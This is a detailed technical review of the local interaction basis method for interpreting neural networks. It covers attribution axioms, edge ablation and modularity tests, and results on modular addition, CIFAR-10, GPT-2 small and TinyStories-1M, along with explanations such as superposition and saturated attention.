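The first property matters for the same reason that a basis should be independent of parameters. Some older methods, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that their scores may reflect the architecture as well as the function.

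Other methods also satisfy the first four properties, but they can give different scores. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight path from zero, along which x₁ is always smaller, so it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Another method changes the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time and averages over the possible orders. Whichever input comes second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Apollo Research argues that the fifth property settles the choice, because only the straight path satisfies it.

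But the proof has a gap. It relies on a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the costs of a project, which assumes that extra demand never makes the project cheaper. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that methods outside Friedman's class then also satisfy the first four properties. They repair the theorem by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores when the function never decreases. Integrated gradients is still a reasonable choice, but not the only one. One reader of the Apollo post also rejected the second property, doubting that any sensible method could divide up the whole value.

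### The shortcut for ReLU layers

For a ReLU layer with its biases folded into the weights, the integral is unnecessary. Scaling the activation by a positive α scales every neuron's input by α, so no neuron switches on or off along the path and the derivative stays constant. For example, if y = ReLU(2a − b) and the activation (a, b) is (3, 1), the derivatives are 2 and −1 along the whole path from zero. The scores are therefore 6 and −1, which add up to 5, the value of y. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same shortcut as an approximation for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Attention layers don't have this scaling property, so they still need the integral.

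Folding in the biases has a side effect that the LIB paper doesn't discuss. The 1s in y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) become an input c, giving y = c − ReLU(c − x), and the integration path now starts with c at zero as well as x. For c = 1 and x = 2, the ReLU is off along the entire path, so c gets the full score of 1 and x gets zero, which is the result integrated gradients was meant to avoid. A feature that has saturated the next layer can therefore have no visible edge to that layer.

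Apollo Research asks whether the bias should start from zero too, and says it has no principled way to choose a baseline. If the baseline is the average activation instead, the baselines of neighbouring layers may not match. For example, if a neuron's input is −2 or 2 equally often, its average input is 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, but its average output is 1. The scores then no longer add up to the next layer's deviation from its own average. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting with assumptions built into it. Lundstrom and colleagues note that in image models, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even in a picture of a blackbird.

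### Combining the scores from many inputs

On a single input, the fifth property makes the search for a good basis trivial. One can always point an axis along the activation, and that axis then explains everything. A useful edge has to summarise many inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues take the root mean square:

E_ij = √(mean over x of A_ij(x)²)

A plain sum would let positive and negative scores cancel. If the next feature equals 2f, and f is 3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half, the scores are 6 and −6. Their sum is zero, but their root mean square is 6. Since LIB centres its features, every purely linear connection would average to zero.

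Squaring has its own drawbacks. The edges no longer sum to a meaningful total, and they don't show whether one feature raises or lowers another. Rare connections also look weak. A connection that contributes 10 on one input in 10,000 gets the same score, 0.1, as one that contributes 0.1 on every input. A reply under the Apollo post suggests setting the threshold for a relevant edge low enough to keep such cases. In transformers, opposite effects from two tokens can still cancel, because the formula adds them before squaring.

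### Removing edges

Bushnaq and colleagues measure interaction sparsity by ablating edges to find how few the network needs. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they compute the next layer twice, once with j set to zero and once with j intact. They take feature i from the first version and all the other features from the second, then run the rest of the network on the combination. When they remove many edges at once, each feature of the next layer may need a different set of inputs zeroed, so one trial can require computing the next layer once for each of its features.

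The full test has three steps:

1. Sort the edges between two layers by size.
2. Remove the smallest ones and check whether accuracy or loss stays within a chosen limit.
3. Repeat with more or fewer edges, halving the range each time, until the smallest sufficient number is clear.

For two layers as wide as GPT-2 Small's residual stream, 20 halvings are enough to find the exact number. Bushnaq and colleagues typically needed 10 to 20.

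The result depends on how well an edge's size indicates its importance. For a linear step from uncorrelated, centred features, size exactly determines the effect on the next layer: removing a set of edges causes a mean squared error equal to the sum of their squares. With correlated features, size can be very misleading. Suppose a and b are always equal and y = 3a − 3b. Then y is always zero, so removing both edges changes nothing, even though both are large. Removing only one of them causes an error.

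Zeroing features can also put the network in a state it never reaches on real data, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same complaint about tests that alter an image's pixels, since performance might drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Zero is at least a feature's average value in a centred basis, but it usually isn't a neuron's, so a fair comparison would centre the neurons first.

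The halving search assumes that performance only gets worse as it removes more edges. If removing some edges improves performance, the search can settle on the wrong number of edges. The result also depends on the allowed drop in performance. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, which they describe as relatively large and arbitrary. That limit is acceptable for comparing two bases, but staying within it doesn't show that the removed edges were unimportant.

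### Testing individual features

A feature with strong incoming edges but no outgoing ones is probably irrelevant to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues counted such features by eye among the first 25 nodes of a middle layer, and expected some false positives. Whether a feature appears to have no outgoing edges depends on how the graph scales and draws them, and a saturated feature may look irrelevant when it isn't. The test also favours LIB, which is designed to drop directions that have no effect. Principal components fail the test almost automatically when taken just before a matrix that ignores some directions, although one could run PCA after the matrix instead. Removing a suspect feature and measuring the change in the output would be a more reliable check.

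If researchers already know a variable that the network ought to use, they can measure how purely a feature represents it by calculating the share of the feature's variance that the variable explains. Suppose a feature is 1 and 3 on two pictures of animals, and −3 and −1 on two of vehicles. Its variance is 5. Replacing each value with its group's average, 2 or −2, leaves a variance of 4, so the distinction between animals and vehicles explains 80% of the variance. In a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, the natural variables are waves of different frequencies. These waves are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so the shares of a feature's variance that they explain add up to 100%.

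The unexplained part may be noise or a second function. To test which, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced an animal-or-vehicle feature's value on each image with the average for that image's true category and checked whether accuracy rose. A rise is good evidence that the network uses the feature for this distinction. It doesn't rule out a small second function, because the benefit of supplying the right answer could outweigh the loss of that function. A low explained share isn't always a fault. In the addition network, Bushnaq and colleagues expected single frequencies before the attention layer but not necessarily in later layers.

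When there is no known variable to compare a feature with, one has to read examples of text that activate it. The examples with the highest activations may be outliers. For one GPT-2 feature, most of the top examples were the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, which didn't explain the feature's behaviour elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore displayed the lowest and highest examples along with examples from four intervals in between. They also suggest writing new prompts to test an interpretation. A mid-range example that doesn't fit an interpretation doesn't necessarily refute it, because if a layer stores features in superposition, weak activations along a real feature's direction will include interference from neighbouring features.

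### Grouping features into modules

A graph with few edges may still be too large to follow, so the next step is to look for modules, groups of features that interact mainly with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues use a modularity score, which is the share of edge weight that falls inside modules minus the share expected if the same nodes were connected at random. Ideally, one would instead count how many nodes must be removed to disconnect two groups, but that takes too much computation.

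Suppose features a and b feed features c and d. The edges a–c and b–d have weight 3, and the edges a–d and b–c have weight 1. With the modules {a, c} and {b, d}, 6 of the 8 units of weight lie inside modules, or 75%. Random connections would give 50%, so the score is 0.25. Putting all four features in one module scores 0, because all the weight would lie inside it with random connections too.

The Leiden algorithm is fast enough for large graphs. It searches for the grouping with the highest score, so it will usually find some modules even in a random graph, and the score needs to be compared with scores from graphs with shuffled edges. The algorithm also has a resolution setting that affects the size of the modules, which Bushnaq and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.5 for their clearest example. If researchers adjust this setting until the modules look meaningful, the result partly reflects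 their choice.

### Why the edges are on a logarithmic scale

Before running the algorithm, Bushnaq and colleagues replace each edge E by log(E/c), where c is the smallest edge that the network needs to keep its performance. With c = 0.01, edges of 10 and 0.1 become 6.9 and 2.3, so three edges of 0.1 count as much as one edge of 10.

The reason is that training may favour modular networks, as Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the degeneracy paper. Singular learning theory predicts a preference for solutions with many free directions. If two modules don't interact, a free change in one can't interfere with a free change in the other, so their free directions add up.

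Now suppose a feature v in the first module also feeds the second. Changes to the first module that alter v may conflict with changes to the second, so only changes that don't alter v are sure to remain free. Each feature that crosses between the modules therefore adds a constraint.

A weak link between modules imposes only a loose constraint. If v enters the second module with weight w, shifting v by δ adds about w²δ² to the behavioural loss, so a loss tolerance of ε allows δ² to be as large as about ε/w². From this, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that the link removes a number of free directions proportional to log(w/√ε). For ε = 0.0001, a link of weight 0.01 removes none, and two links of weight 0.1 together remove as many as one link of weight 1.

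This addition is valid only if the constraints are independent. If two features always carry the same value, fixing one also fixes the other, so the second link removes no more free directions and the logarithms count the same constraint twice. Bushnaq and colleagues expect full independence to be rare and offer the formula as a starting guess. They also assume that links of equal weight remove similar numbers of free directions. They ignore free directions that change the links themselves, so they don't claim that more modular networks always have more freedom overall.

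Using the formula in a graph adds another approximation, because the argument is based on the number of features that cross between modules, while the modularity score is based on the number of edges. One feature that feeds ten features in another module is a single constraint but has ten edges. The logarithm is better motivated than raw edge sizes, but failing to find modules this way is weak evidence that a network has none.

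### Which baselines a claim needs

Bushnaq and colleagues compare LIB with PCA, which they call a minimal baseline. Because LIB starts with PCA, the comparison helps show what information about later layers adds, but differences in scaling complicate it. In their graphs for the addition network, the principal components are whitened, so a component that later layers ignore has the same variance as one they depend on, and its incoming edges look just as strong. LIB instead scales features by importance. If the ablation tests used the same scaling, LIB could need fewer edges partly because the scaling gave a better order for removing them. Rescaling each principal component by its effect on the next layer would separate the benefit of LIB's scaling from that of its directions.

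A random rotation of the whitened activations shows how much sparsity to expect from an arbitrary basis. If edge strengths followed a normal distribution centred on zero, removing the weakest half would lose only about 7% of the total squared strength. Finding that a network can do without most of its edges is therefore weak evidence that a basis is good unless a random basis does worse. In layers with an entry-by-entry nonlinearity, the neurons are another necessary baseline, because a new basis should improve on the axes that the architecture already provides.

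Repeating the test on networks trained from several random seeds makes it less likely that a result is due to chance. In one comparison on the addition task, LIB's entire apparent advantage in purity came from one of five seeds. The basis should also be tested on data that wasn't used to compute it, since a basis can fit the quirks of a particular sample.

### Sparse connections without nameable features

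Even a basis that beats all of these baselines on sparsity may have features that nobody can name. For example, LIB gives a linear network one-to-one connections, the fewest possible for a basis that keeps all the features in use, even if the weights are random and the network has learned nothing.

Interaction sparsity and interpretability need separate tests, because features that are easy to describe can also have dense connections. For example, a feature that marks the first token of a text may affect almost everything that attention computes. A method that optimizes only for sparse interactions could split up such a feature or mix it with others to reduce the number of edges.

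## Results on small networks

Before applying the local interaction basis (LIB) to language models, Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on two kinds of small network. One kind adds numbers, and earlier researchers had already worked out how such networks do this, so the features can be compared with a known answer. The other kind sorts small photographs into ten classes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds and compared LIB with principal component analysis (PCA).

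### How a small transformer adds

The adding network receives two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 112 and has to output their sum modulo 113, meaning the remainder after dividing by 113. For 60 and 70, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this:

1. The embedding turns x into cos(wx) and sin(wx), and does the same for y. Here w = 2πk/113, and the network uses a handful of whole-number frequencies k.
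2. Attention and the MLP combine these values into cos(w(x + y)) and sin(w(x + y)), using identities such as cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn these two values into cos(w(x + y − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
4. The score for c is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. With k = 49, the neighbours score −0.91, but the answer that is 30 too high scores 0.998. If the network adds the scores for frequencies 49, 38 and 36, the correct answer scores 3 and the one that is 30 too high scores only 0.91.

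The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. The map from the 512 MLP neurons to the output had a rank of about 10, with one cosine and one sine for each frequency. So only about ten directions in that layer affect the output much, and a good basis should isolate them.

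Studies of modular addition consistently find the circles in the first step, according to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026). The second step varies more, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two proposed versions. A "clock" circuit multiplies the cosines and sines, as above, while in a "pizza" circuit attention adds the two points on the circle as vectors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced different circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues expected the clock version, but individual frequencies are the natural variables in both.

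Their networks had the same design as Nanda's, with four attention heads and no LayerNorm. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and for computing both bases. All five networks reached 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

### Features that later layers ignore

LIB's clearest advantage on this task was that it left out directions that have no effect. In the layer just before the output weights, PCA returned many features with no visible connection to the output, while LIB returned none. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that PCA's failure here is "in some sense trivial", because running PCA after the output weights would avoid it.

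The layer between attention and the MLP is a better test because no such fix is available there. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly counted the features in this layer that had incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They report 14 for PCA and 3 for LIB over all five seeds, although the PCA features they list individually add up to 15. LIB had fewer in every seed. All of these features ranked below the first 15 in their basis, so the difference concerns less important features.

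They attribute this to information in the residual stream that the MLP doesn't use. Similarly, the embedding in Nanda and colleagues' network contained six frequencies of appreciable size, but later layers made significant use of only five. PCA would keep the sixth if it varied enough, whereas an interaction basis should rank it near the bottom.

### Whether each feature has one frequency

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested how purely each feature represents a single wave, such as cos(7x + 7y). They counted a feature as pure if one wave explained more than 90% of its variance. The table gives the number of pure features among the ten highest-ranked in each of three layers, so the maximum is 30.

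| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

LIB has the higher total only because of seed 4. Across the other four seeds, PCA leads by 63 to 61, because it is ahead by two on seed 0 and the methods tie on the other three. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB has no consistent advantage in purity.

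The table doesn't show why PCA did so badly on seed 4. Two frequencies may have had almost the same variance, in which case PCA can't reliably separate them. LIB has a similar weakness when two frequencies are almost equally important. In Nanda's network, the five frequencies contributed to the output with relative strengths of about 44, 42, 45, 67 and 63. Importance depends on the square of the strength, so the first and third differ by only a few percent, and a little sampling noise could mix them. The cosine and sine of one frequency are also almost equally important, but mixing those two is harmless because it only shifts the wave.

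Fewer than half of the features passed the test in either basis, but some of the failures may be acceptable. Bushnaq and colleagues expected pure features mainly before attention, because multiplying waves of different frequencies produces terms that don't help with addition. A feature can also fail the test even if it contains only one frequency. In cos(7x) + cos(7y), for example, each wave explains half of the variance, so the feature doesn't count as pure. A pizza circuit would produce many such sums after attention.

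### Edges and modules

In the edge ablation test, Bushnaq and colleagues required each network to keep its accuracy above 99.9%. Across attention, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all five networks. If the two methods were equally good, LIB would need fewer edges in all five about 3% of the time. Across the MLP, LIB needed fewer edges in three networks and PCA in two, which is no better than chance. Other accuracy thresholds gave similar results. LIB also tended to need slightly fewer features, but this depended heavily on the seed.

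Both tests compare LIB only with PCA, although the neurons themselves would be a strong baseline for the MLP. Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons in their network respond to just one frequency, and that the network's calculations are mostly aligned with the neuron axes. LIB could match PCA on such a layer and still be worse than the original neuron basis.

In the clearest result, the graph's modules mostly correspond to separate frequencies, the most important being 49, 38 and 36. Bushnaq and colleagues call this example cherry-picked. It comes from the simplest of the five networks, the only one for which they lowered the resolution setting of the module-finding algorithm. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and they conclude that the algorithm doesn't find modules reliably.

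Apollo Research's online summary of the work overstates these results. Bushnaq and colleagues write there that on the small networks they found a basis that "contains only computationally-relevant features" and has sparser interactions. The first claim doesn't account for the three apparently unused features, and the interactions are sparser for attention but not consistently for the MLP.

### The published comparison of the global and local bases

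Bushnaq and colleagues compared the global interaction basis (GIB) with LIB on one of the five addition networks (seed 0). The table shows how many edges each basis needed to keep the network's accuracy.

| | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GIB | 131 | 82 |
| LIB | 133 | 82 |

The layers on either side of attention each have 128 dimensions, so up to 16,384 edges are possible between them. Both bases needed less than 1% of these. The features in the two graphs were very similar but not identical, and neither graph was clearly easier to interpret.

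These counts are very little evidence for choosing between the methods. As explained earlier, the two bases should differ in this network only in the layer before attention, so the matching counts of 82 across the MLP were expected. The only informative comparison is 131 edges against 133, from one seed, and a difference of two edges could easily be noise. More importantly, a one-layer network can't show whether the bases diverge over many layers.

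Bushnaq and colleagues tried GIB on only one other network in the same paper, TinyStories-1M, which could have been a better test because it has eight layers. They say that the sparsity and graphs were again similar, but the edge counts they give for GIB are from the addition network.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses the same kind of matrix, averaging JᵀJ over 8,000 events to rank the directions of a 256-entry activation by their effect on a prediction head. It keeps a direction only if it reappears in an independent part of the data, a check that would also be useful for interaction bases. But the paper treats the head as a single step, so the next layer is also the final one. This makes the local and global matrices the same, so the results can't help decide between them.

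### Sparser interactions in an image classifier

The second kind of network classifies images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Each network has two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons and classifies between 46.6% and 48.4% of the test images correctly. Guessing would get 10% right, a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 41%, and an early convolutional network, which compares neighbouring pixels, got 87%. Bushnaq and colleagues expect networks this simple to rely on cues such as hue and brightness, so any features found here will be crude.

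To keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA at every layer and for every seed. This result is much more consistent than the one for modular addition. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, even though the full graph looks dense. By comparison, the weight matrix between the two hidden layers has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries.

However, part of LIB's advantage follows from the shape of the network. The last hidden layer feeds only ten output scores, so at most ten of its 60 directions can affect the output. LIB drops the rest, while PCA keeps every direction along which the activations vary. LIB therefore also has fewer possible edges between the first hidden layer and the last. At the input, the network reads 3,072 pixel values through 60 weighted sums, so LIB keeps at most 60 directions there. A fairer comparison would apply PCA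 to the values after each weight matrix, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest for the similar problem in the addition network. The published results don't show how much of the gap would remain.

### A direction that separates animals from vehicles

In the LIB graph for seed 0, a path of unusually strong edges runs from the input to the output. All the features on it help distinguish animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues say there are five classes of each, but Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists six kinds of animal (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four kinds of vehicle (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so always answering "animal" would be right 60% of the time.

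Adding up the whole network's probabilities for the animal classes and for the vehicle classes gave the right category for 88.2% of images and an AUROC of 0.946. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher animal score than a randomly chosen vehicle, so random guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of classes. A single LIB direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932. LIB found one such direction in every layer, even among the pixels, whereas PCA spread the distinction between animals and vehicles over several directions. The pattern was similar for all five seeds.

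The final-layer result is weaker evidence for LIB than it looks, because a PCA of the ten output scores would have found the same direction. The step from the last hidden layer to the scores is linear, so LIB's features just before that step are the principal components of the scores, for the same reason as in a linear network. The directions in the earlier layers are better evidence, because there are ReLUs between them and the output.

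### What the correction test can show

The category explained only 54% of the variance of the animal–vehicle feature. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the feature to its average for each image's true category, accuracy on the ten-class task rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. They take this as evidence that they interpreted the feature correctly.

The correction gives the network part of the answer, so the higher accuracy isn't an improvement in the network itself. If the network gets the category right on 88.2% of images and the class right on 47.6%, it picks the correct class in about 54% of the cases where it has the right category. If it did equally well on the other 11.8% once given their category, accuracy would rise by about 6.4 points, to 54.0%. This estimate is rough, since the images the network puts in the wrong category are probably harder than average, but it shows that supplying the category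 could account for most or all of the observed gain of 7 points.

The test does show that later layers use this feature as information about the category, because inserting the label somewhere the network ignored would not have helped. Supplying a true label does not always help, however. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports similar tests on networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the final answer from them. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones usually reduced errors, but it slightly increased them in a model whose internal concepts matched the named ones poorly. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

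A control with the wrong labels would strengthen the evidence. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes one for a classifier that uses named concepts. Raising the values of the concepts that were actually present increased accuracy on bird photographs from 76.46% to 83.16%. When the researchers shuffled which label went with which concept, accuracy fell to 53.54%. Bushnaq and colleagues could have shuffled the animal and vehicle labels, or applied their correction to a different direction, such as the best principal component. The second control would show whether LIB's direction is better than others that also carry the category.

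Neither control would show whether the remaining 46% of the variance has a function. One could test this by replacing the feature with its average for the category the network itself predicts, which removes the same variation without giving the network new information. If accuracy stayed the same, the variation would probably be noise. If accuracy fell, the network would be using the feature for something else as well.

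## Results on language models and the reasons given for them

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried the local interaction basis (LIB) on two pretrained language models, GPT-2 small (85 million parameters) and TinyStories-1M (1 million parameters).

### Four directions that track position

The four highest-ranked LIB directions in GPT-2 small represent a token's position in the text. One separates the first token (position 0) from the rest, one rises steadily with position, and two rise and fall in waves. Together, the last three trace a helix, which Adam Yedidia had already described in GPT-2's position embeddings. Position explains about 97% of the variance in these four directions. Bushnaq and colleagues plot these directions for block 6, and most other layers look similar.

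These labels are convincing, but they aren't evidence for LIB, because PCA found very similar directions. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the input, so any method that finds large, regular variation is likely to pick up this positional signal. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the second rotation, which uses the Jacobians, did not seem to make the features easier to interpret.

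### Top examples that mislead

Directions further down the ranking were much harder to label. Feature 105 in block 6 responds most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware". Some examples that activate it less strongly also fit this pattern, such as "Bruce Coddle", but others don't.

Feature 109, the one with the "Hawk" graphics card, is more misleading. Its strongest examples also include surnames beginning with H, and its most negative ones are mostly "cos" and similar tokens. A label based only on these extremes, such as "names with H versus cosines", would explain none of the examples in between, where most of the data lies. The top 20 examples out of 500,000 tokens make up 0.004% of the sample, and a single document that repeats an unusual word can supply most of them.

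Bushnaq and colleagues also picked three features from the same block at random. Feature 304 had its most negative values on words related to watching, but this didn't explain the rest of its range. They found no clear interpretation for features 82 and 477. They judged all of these features by eye and didn't score them, so they could have missed a small difference in interpretability between LIB and PCA, though probably not a large one.

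### Connections in GPT-2 small

In the interaction graph for block 6, the steps that make up LayerNorm have the expected, mostly one-to-one connections. The variance feature's strongest input is the position-0 direction, because GPT-2's activation at the first token is unusually large. Across attention, the position-0 direction and the steadily rising direction connect strongly to most of the output features, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the remaining connections, which were relatively dense, and found no evidence of modules.

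In the edge ablation test, removing 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis increased the loss by less than 0.1. A step between two layers of width 768 has 589,824 possible edges, so between about 29,000 and 118,000 still remain. The image classifier needed about 25 edges per step, and the addition network in the published comparison needed at most 133.

The allowed increase is also large. It multiplies perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average) by e^0.1, an increase of about 10%. The test allows this much damage from removing edges from a single step, so removing them from every step at once would probably do much more damage.

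LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the differences were small and noisy. Apollo Research was harsher in its online summary, writing that sparsity on GPT-2 small increased "not at all". The two verdicts are equivalent for anyone who wants to use LIB on a model of this size, because a person could not follow the graph in either case.

### A smaller model with more data

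On TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across every attention and MLP layer. Results were mixed for the LayerNorm steps, but these are very sparse in both bases. Apollo Research's summary calls the overall gain slight.

A similar gain would not have made the graph of GPT-2 small readable, because removing 90% of the edges instead of 80% would still leave about 59,000 per step, down from about 118,000.

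This leaves two explanations for the better result on TinyStories-1M. LIB may work better on small models, or it may need more data than it had on GPT-2 small. The Jacobian step used about 156,000 tokens for each dimension of the stream on TinyStories-1M, but only about 670 on GPT-2 small. One could test the two explanations with little compute by recomputing the TinyStories basis from about 210 sequences, which would match GPT-2's ratio. If LIB kept its advantage, the amount of data would be an unlikely explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report such a test.

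### Why superposition would defeat any basis

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed on language models because it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A small example shows how superposition would cause this failure. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.87)
- c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Exactly one of the three features is active on each input, with strength 1, and all three are equally common. Their directions add to zero, so c = −a − b. If we choose a and b as the basis, feature c has the coordinates (−1, −1). Someone reading the first coordinate would see 1 for feature a, 0 for b and −1 for c, and might mistake a and c for opposite values of one variable.

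Choosing another basis doesn't help. A coordinate that responded only to a would have to be zero along b and c, which span the plane, so it would be zero everywhere. The same argument applies to larger layers. If a layer of width 768 stores 10,000 features, and any 768 of their directions are independent, every coordinate responds to at least 9,233 features. Many of these responses could be weak, so a basis might still line up approximately with a few features, but its 768 axes are too few for all 10,000.

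LIB also can't determine a unique pair of axes in this example. Suppose the next and final layer has three ReLU neurons, each with one of the three directions as its weights. Only the neuron for the active feature switches on, and its gradient is that feature's direction. Averaged over the data, both the covariance matrix and the importance matrix are half the identity. Every rotation is therefore equally good for PCA and LIB, and the axes the software returns would depend on sampling noise.

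Superposition could also explain the dense connections. According to a preliminary note from the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, if two layers both store features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition as well. The note's term for the unwanted connections is "interference weights". For example, suppose a linear step copies the plane above unchanged. If we read the next layer along a, b and c, each feature connects to its own copy with strength 1 and to each of the other two copies with strength −0.5. All nine connections are nonzero, although the step only copies three features.

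The position directions fit this explanation because every token has a position, and features that were active most of the time got their own axes in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The addition network also fits, because only about ten directions in its MLP layer matter much for the output, so it does not need to store more features than dimensions.

Superposition alone doesn't predict that LIB would do better relative to PCA on TinyStories-1M than on GPT-2 small. With only 64 dimensions, TinyStories-1M should need superposition at least as much as GPT-2 small, unless simple children's stories require far fewer features. Superposition may still be the main reason the features were hard to interpret on both models.

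Bushnaq and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, which would have required an overcomplete version of LIB. Their only relevant comparison is a remark that features from sparse autoencoders seemed subjectively easier to interpret. According to Apollo Research, they left superposition out partly to bet on a different approach from other research in the field.

An overcomplete dictionary might not be enough either. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* later argued that the features a model uses need not form a basis or a dictionary for its activations. For example, one circuit might read x and y from a layer while another reads x + y and x − y. The network computes with all four variables, but any two of them describe the activation completely, so a method that looks for a compact description won't necessarily return all four.

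This also limits what one can expect from adding information about later layers. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq include joint PCAs of activations and gradients among the methods that use such information. LIB is one such method, and its results suggest that gradients don't help much if the features can't be described in the form the method assumes.

### Saturated attention

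A commenter on Apollo Research's post suggested that LIB might miss important features because of saturated softmaxes. The softmax in an attention head turns a score for each token into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens and equal scores, the derivative of one weight with respect to its score is 0.25. If the scores are 10 and 0, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0, and the derivative falls to about 0.000045. A feature that determines which token the head attends to could seem unimportant, even though a large change to it would make the head attend to a different token. The information the head copies from the chosen token still has a normal gradient.

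One of the researchers replied that evaluating gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. Such a path can pass through activations where the softmax isn't saturated, so it should reveal at least some of the missing effects. The researcher added that two nodes always connected by a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit, though that bit may matter a lot.

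Softmax saturation is the only proposed explanation that the researchers report testing, and the result counts against it. The reply includes no numbers, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. But saturated softmaxes also wouldn't easily explain why connections across the MLPs were dense, because an MLP contains no softmax. They could affect those connections only indirectly, through the importance that LIB assigns to the features after the MLP.

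### Too little data and unusual tokens

The small Jacobian sample for GPT-2 small is another possible cause. It could explain why LIB failed to improve on the principal components, but not why the principal components were themselves hard to interpret, since PCA doesn't use Jacobians. It is therefore a plausible cause of the small, noisy difference in sparsity, but a less convincing explanation for the whole negative result.

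Averages over tokens could also give too much weight to the first token. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, a direction that only separates the first token from the rest has a value of about 32 standard deviations at that token. A change at the first token can also affect all 1,024 positions through attention, while a change at the last token can affect only its own position, and the importance matrix sums these effects.

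Edge strengths have a similar problem because they are root mean squares. An edge that contributes 100 at position 0 and nothing elsewhere has a strength of about 3.1, so it ranks above an edge that contributes 3 at every position. The ablation test could then keep edges that matter for one token and remove edges that matter throughout the text.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't report computing the basis or the edges without the first token, which would be a simple check. Leaving that token out might change the ranking and the edge counts, but it probably wouldn't make the remaining features easy to interpret, because PCA already puts much of the variation the token causes into a few directions.

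### Fewer parameters, more features

Another comment on the post raises a tension between superposition and singular learning theory, which inspired the interaction basis. The theory suggests that a trained network has fewer parameters that matter than it has in total. In the degeneracy paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call the number that matter at a given tolerance the effective parameter count, and conjecture that a description free of all degeneracy would need only that many parameters. The best description of the weights would then have fewer parameters than the network, while under superposition the best description of the activations would have more features than the layer has dimensions.

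The commenter saw no contradiction here, but thought that if both are true, the network must have a special and possibly fragile relationship to its data. The example of three features in a plane shows how this can happen. Its three ReLU neurons have six weights in total. The neuron for feature a has to output 1 when a is active and 0 when b or c is. Its weights are (1, 0), but (1, t) also works for any t between −0.58 and 0.58, because the neuron still stays off for b and c. The weights of the other two neurons can vary in the same way, so only three of the six weights matter, even though the layer stores three features in two dimensions.

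This freedom depends on the features never being active together. If a and b were both active, the activation would be (0.5, 0.87) and the neuron for a would output 0.5 + 0.87t, so changing t would change the output. A network with many sparse features could have many free parameters on its training data, some of which would no longer be free on inputs that combine features in new ways.

LIB can't detect this freedom. The activations span the whole plane and the Jacobians span all three neurons, so the approximation behind the interaction basis gives 2 × 3 = 6 parameters that matter, twice the true number. The error comes from assuming that activations and Jacobians are independent, when each neuron switches on only for its own feature. Without that assumption, the Hessian for each neuron has a single direction with nonzero curvature, and the three directions are a, b and c. The curvature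 of the loss therefore identifies the features in this example, but they form an overcomplete set, which no basis can contain.

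## Final-layer Jacobians in current language models

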